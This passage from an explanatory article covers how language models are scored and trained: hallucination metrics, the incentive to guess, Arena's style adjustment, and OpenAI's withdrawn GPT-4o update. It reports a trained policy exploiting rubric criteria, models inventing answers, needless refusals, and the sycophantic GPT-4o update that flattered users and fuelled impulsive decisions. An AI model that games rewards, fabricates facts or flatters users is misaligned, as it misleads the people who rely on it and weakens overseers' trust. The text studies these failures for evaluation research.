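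The researchers also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most. The 8B model then scored 27.0 in medicine, compared with 28.2 with the original weights. They suggest the extra weight went to the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Randomly omitting criteria conflicts with using gates when a single criterion is essential. If the rubric leaves out the ambulance advice in half the training steps, the policy can earn full credit at those steps without giving it, and the training signal for that advice is especially noisy. Yang and colleagues mention that developers could exempt such criteria from omission but did not test this.

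## Evidence from released models: what single scores hide

The training experiments used small models, and the researchers could change one thing at a time. For the large models in public use, outsiders have only test results, votes and whatever the developers disclose, but this evidence can still reveal faults that a good overall score hides.

### Knowing the answer and admitting ignorance

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, tests both whether a model knows facts and whether it admits when it doesn't. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident,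 since declining is better than being wrong. A separate model grades each response as correct (24.8 in the coke example), partially correct (25), incorrect (28.0) or not attempted.

If a model gives c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers and declines a questions, its results are

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

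Artificial Analysis' page on the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the same formula for the hallucination rate and calls the index the net score. A hallucination rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of its answers are false.

Two invented models show what the index leaves out:

| | Model A | Model B |
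|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 10 |
| Declined | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 17% |
| Index | 30 | 30 |

Both models score 30, but A gives three times as many false answers. A journalist who checks every fact might prefer A, because it also gives more correct answers. Someone who acts on the answers without checking them would be safer with B.

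The index equals 100 × (A − H(1 − A)), where A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both written as fractions. The table shows results from autumn 2026, and italics mark the figures calculated from this formula. The rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra come from the company's posts in October and November, and the other published figures come from its page on the test.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
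|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | *59%* | 11% | **54** |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | *65%* | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | **68%** | *69%* | 46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 59% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | **4%** | – |

Three different models lead on the three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but it is also wrong on about 22% of questions, compared with about 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon almost never guesses, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy must be below 49%.

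### How confident a model should be before it answers

Whether a model should guess depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model whose best guess has a probability q of being right can expect to earn

q − k(1 − q)

This is positive, and guessing therefore pays, only if

q > k/(1 + k)

AA-Omniscience sets k to 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. An ordinary accuracy score sets k to 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than declining.

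Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive helps explain why models still make up facts after training meant to prevent it. Of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing is still the better way to score points when the search fails.

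Their mathematics shows that models have an incentive to guess, but not how much of the guessing in released models that incentive causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models with and without a penalty for errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators choose a confidence threshold t first, state it in each question and set the penalty to match:

k = t/(1 − t)

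A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 90% gives 9. Stating the threshold matters because otherwise which models score best depends on an unstated penalty, with a small one favoring models that answer when unsure and a large one favoring models that abstain. The instruction in AA-Omniscience to answer only when confident doesn't set a threshold, so one model could take "confident" to mean 60% and another 95%.

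The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the use. Artificial Analysis (2025) distinguishes facts, which a model should never invent, from tasks such as programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, then in the autumn results Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 68 − 22k per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 − 5k. Fable is therefore the better choice only if k is below about 0.5.

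### Why the hallucination rate can't stand alone

The hallucination rate would mislead as badly as the index if it were the only score. A model that declined every question would score 0 on both, and at the test's launch an index of 0 would have ranked fourth among 36 models. That model would have ranked above GPT-5 at high effort, whose accuracy of 39% and hallucination rate of 81% give an index of about −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but found no model close to declining every question, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of them.

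A second problem is that the denominator shrinks as a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and declines 20, for a rate of 50%. If its next version correctly answers the 20 questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 100%, even though it still gives only 20 wrong answers.

An overall ranking can hide a high or low hallucination rate. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages many tests, and had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 57%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that the model's hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A month earlier, The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that Grok 4.20 scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, against 57 for the two leaders, but had a record low hallucination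 rate of 22%.

Models can guess less without losing accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. The two models differ in too many ways to tell from this comparison what reduced the guessing. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't comparable with the earlier two and doesn't prove that guessing has increased again.

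The Intelligence Index now counts the two criteria separately. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate at 5%. Invented model A would earn 6 + 1.25 = 7.25 of the 15 available points and B would earn 4 + 4.17 = 8.17, so B would rank first even though the two tie on net score and A is more accurate. The other 85% of the index comes from different tests, so good programming results can still offset frequent guessing.

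For legal work, the company uses a gate instead. In its version of a benchmark by the legal software company Harvey, models write memos and other documents from a case file, and three judges check them against a rubric. If a document contains one serious fabrication about the case, the model gets no credit for that task, however well it does on the rubric. The company added this check after Harvey's own studies found that hallucinations were a main reason lawyers preferred one thorough answer over another. To find fabrications, one judge lists suspected false statements, and a second tries to dismiss each one before any score drops to zero.

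### How Arena adjusts votes for style

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers. In 2024, its researchers wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked lower than many users expected. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tested how much of the ranking was due to length and formatting.

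The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A regression then finds the strengths that best fit the votes. To adjust for style, the researchers added four terms:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature: their length, or their number of headings, lists or passages in bold. Each γ is the effect of that feature on votes, estimated from all the comparisons together with the strengths. This is the same kind of model that researchers use to learn weights from choices between answers. For length, the difference is relative:

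z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)/(length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as almost equally long (z = 0.02), but answers of 20 and 40 tokens do not (z = 0.33).

Suppose model A beats model B in 56% of votes, which corresponds to a difference in strength of 0.24. A's answers are twice as long as B's, so z is 1/3. If the effect of length, estimated from the votes for all models, is 0.72, then length accounts for 0.72 × 1/3 = 0.24. This is A's entire lead, so the two models tie in the adjusted ranking.

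After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the latest ChatGPT model, and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

Style wasn't the only reason for the original ranking. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examines comparisons between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini's answers had a distinctive look, with many lists and line breaks, but Claude also refused slightly too many requests. A voter who marks down a needless refusal is judging substance, and none of the four style terms measures refusals.

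### Whether style is a distortion or part of quality

There is good evidence that voters' preference for style can lead them to favor less accurate answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked human annotators and language models to rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The finding that crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive texts also supports this. If votes reward length and polish in this way, an unadjusted ranking gives models credit for writing that hides their mistakes.

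However, a numbered list helps someone assembling a shelf, and an answer that shows its working is longer and often more likely to be right. Li and colleagues warn that their regression can't separate such benefits from taste, because it detects only that longer answers win more often. Like ArmoRM's length correction, the adjustment can therefore penalize a model that explains its reasoning well. The length-adjusted scores that evaluators now report for HealthBench carry the same risk.

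Formatting seems to be part of quality when it helps a reader use a correct answer, and a distortion when it makes a wrong answer more convincing. A bulleted list can do either, depending on its content, so a single coefficient for lists can't separate the two effects. Researchers could separate them by showing people the same content in two formats and measuring both their votes and how well they complete a task with the answer. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials of length and formatting for this reason.

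Until then, the ordinary ranking estimates which model's answers people prefer as written, and the adjusted ranking estimates which they would prefer if the answers looked alike. Neither predicts what would happen if a developer told a wordy model to be brief, because shortening an answer usually changes its content too.

Adjusting for some features also leaves others that models can exploit. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models on the site sounded more emotional than older ones, and they extended the regression to emojis and positive tone. Arena acknowledges that a cheerful tone may also go with better answers, so this adjustment has the same weakness as the one for length. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites research suggesting that a model's leaderboard position may partly reflect adaptation to the site rather than general ability.

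### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A reward based on users' approval can also change a model that hundreds of millions of people use. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

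OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that it trains its models with several reward signals, which cover things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data.

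OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. OpenAI hasn't published the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the feedback reward and one other change each favour the flattering answer by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.1, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them in one model, and separate tests can't detect this reversal.

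The withdrawal is fairly strong evidence that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, because the problem appeared with the update. It doesn't show which change was responsible, since OpenAI removed them all at once. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. To find out which changes were responsible, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one change and compare how sycophantic they are. Outsiders can't run this test or check the company's account of its rewards.

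### Why the tests missed it

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't yet made that research part of the release process.

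The trial with users was a particularly weak check because it measured, among other things, how often people pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the same feedback that the new reward used. A policy that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on this measure. Yuan and colleagues' comparison had the same problem, since it used equal weights for both training and scoring.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company chose favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

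OpenAI then changed how it approves new models. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give direct feedback, and said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. Most importantly, it let problems such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the trial with users looked good.

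This lets a serious fault in behaviour block a release, so approval from users can no longer make up for it. It doesn't specify how OpenAI combines the rewards during training. It can also block a release only for faults that someone looks for or happens to notice, and in April 2025 the testers who noticed something wrong couldn't yet say exactly what it was.
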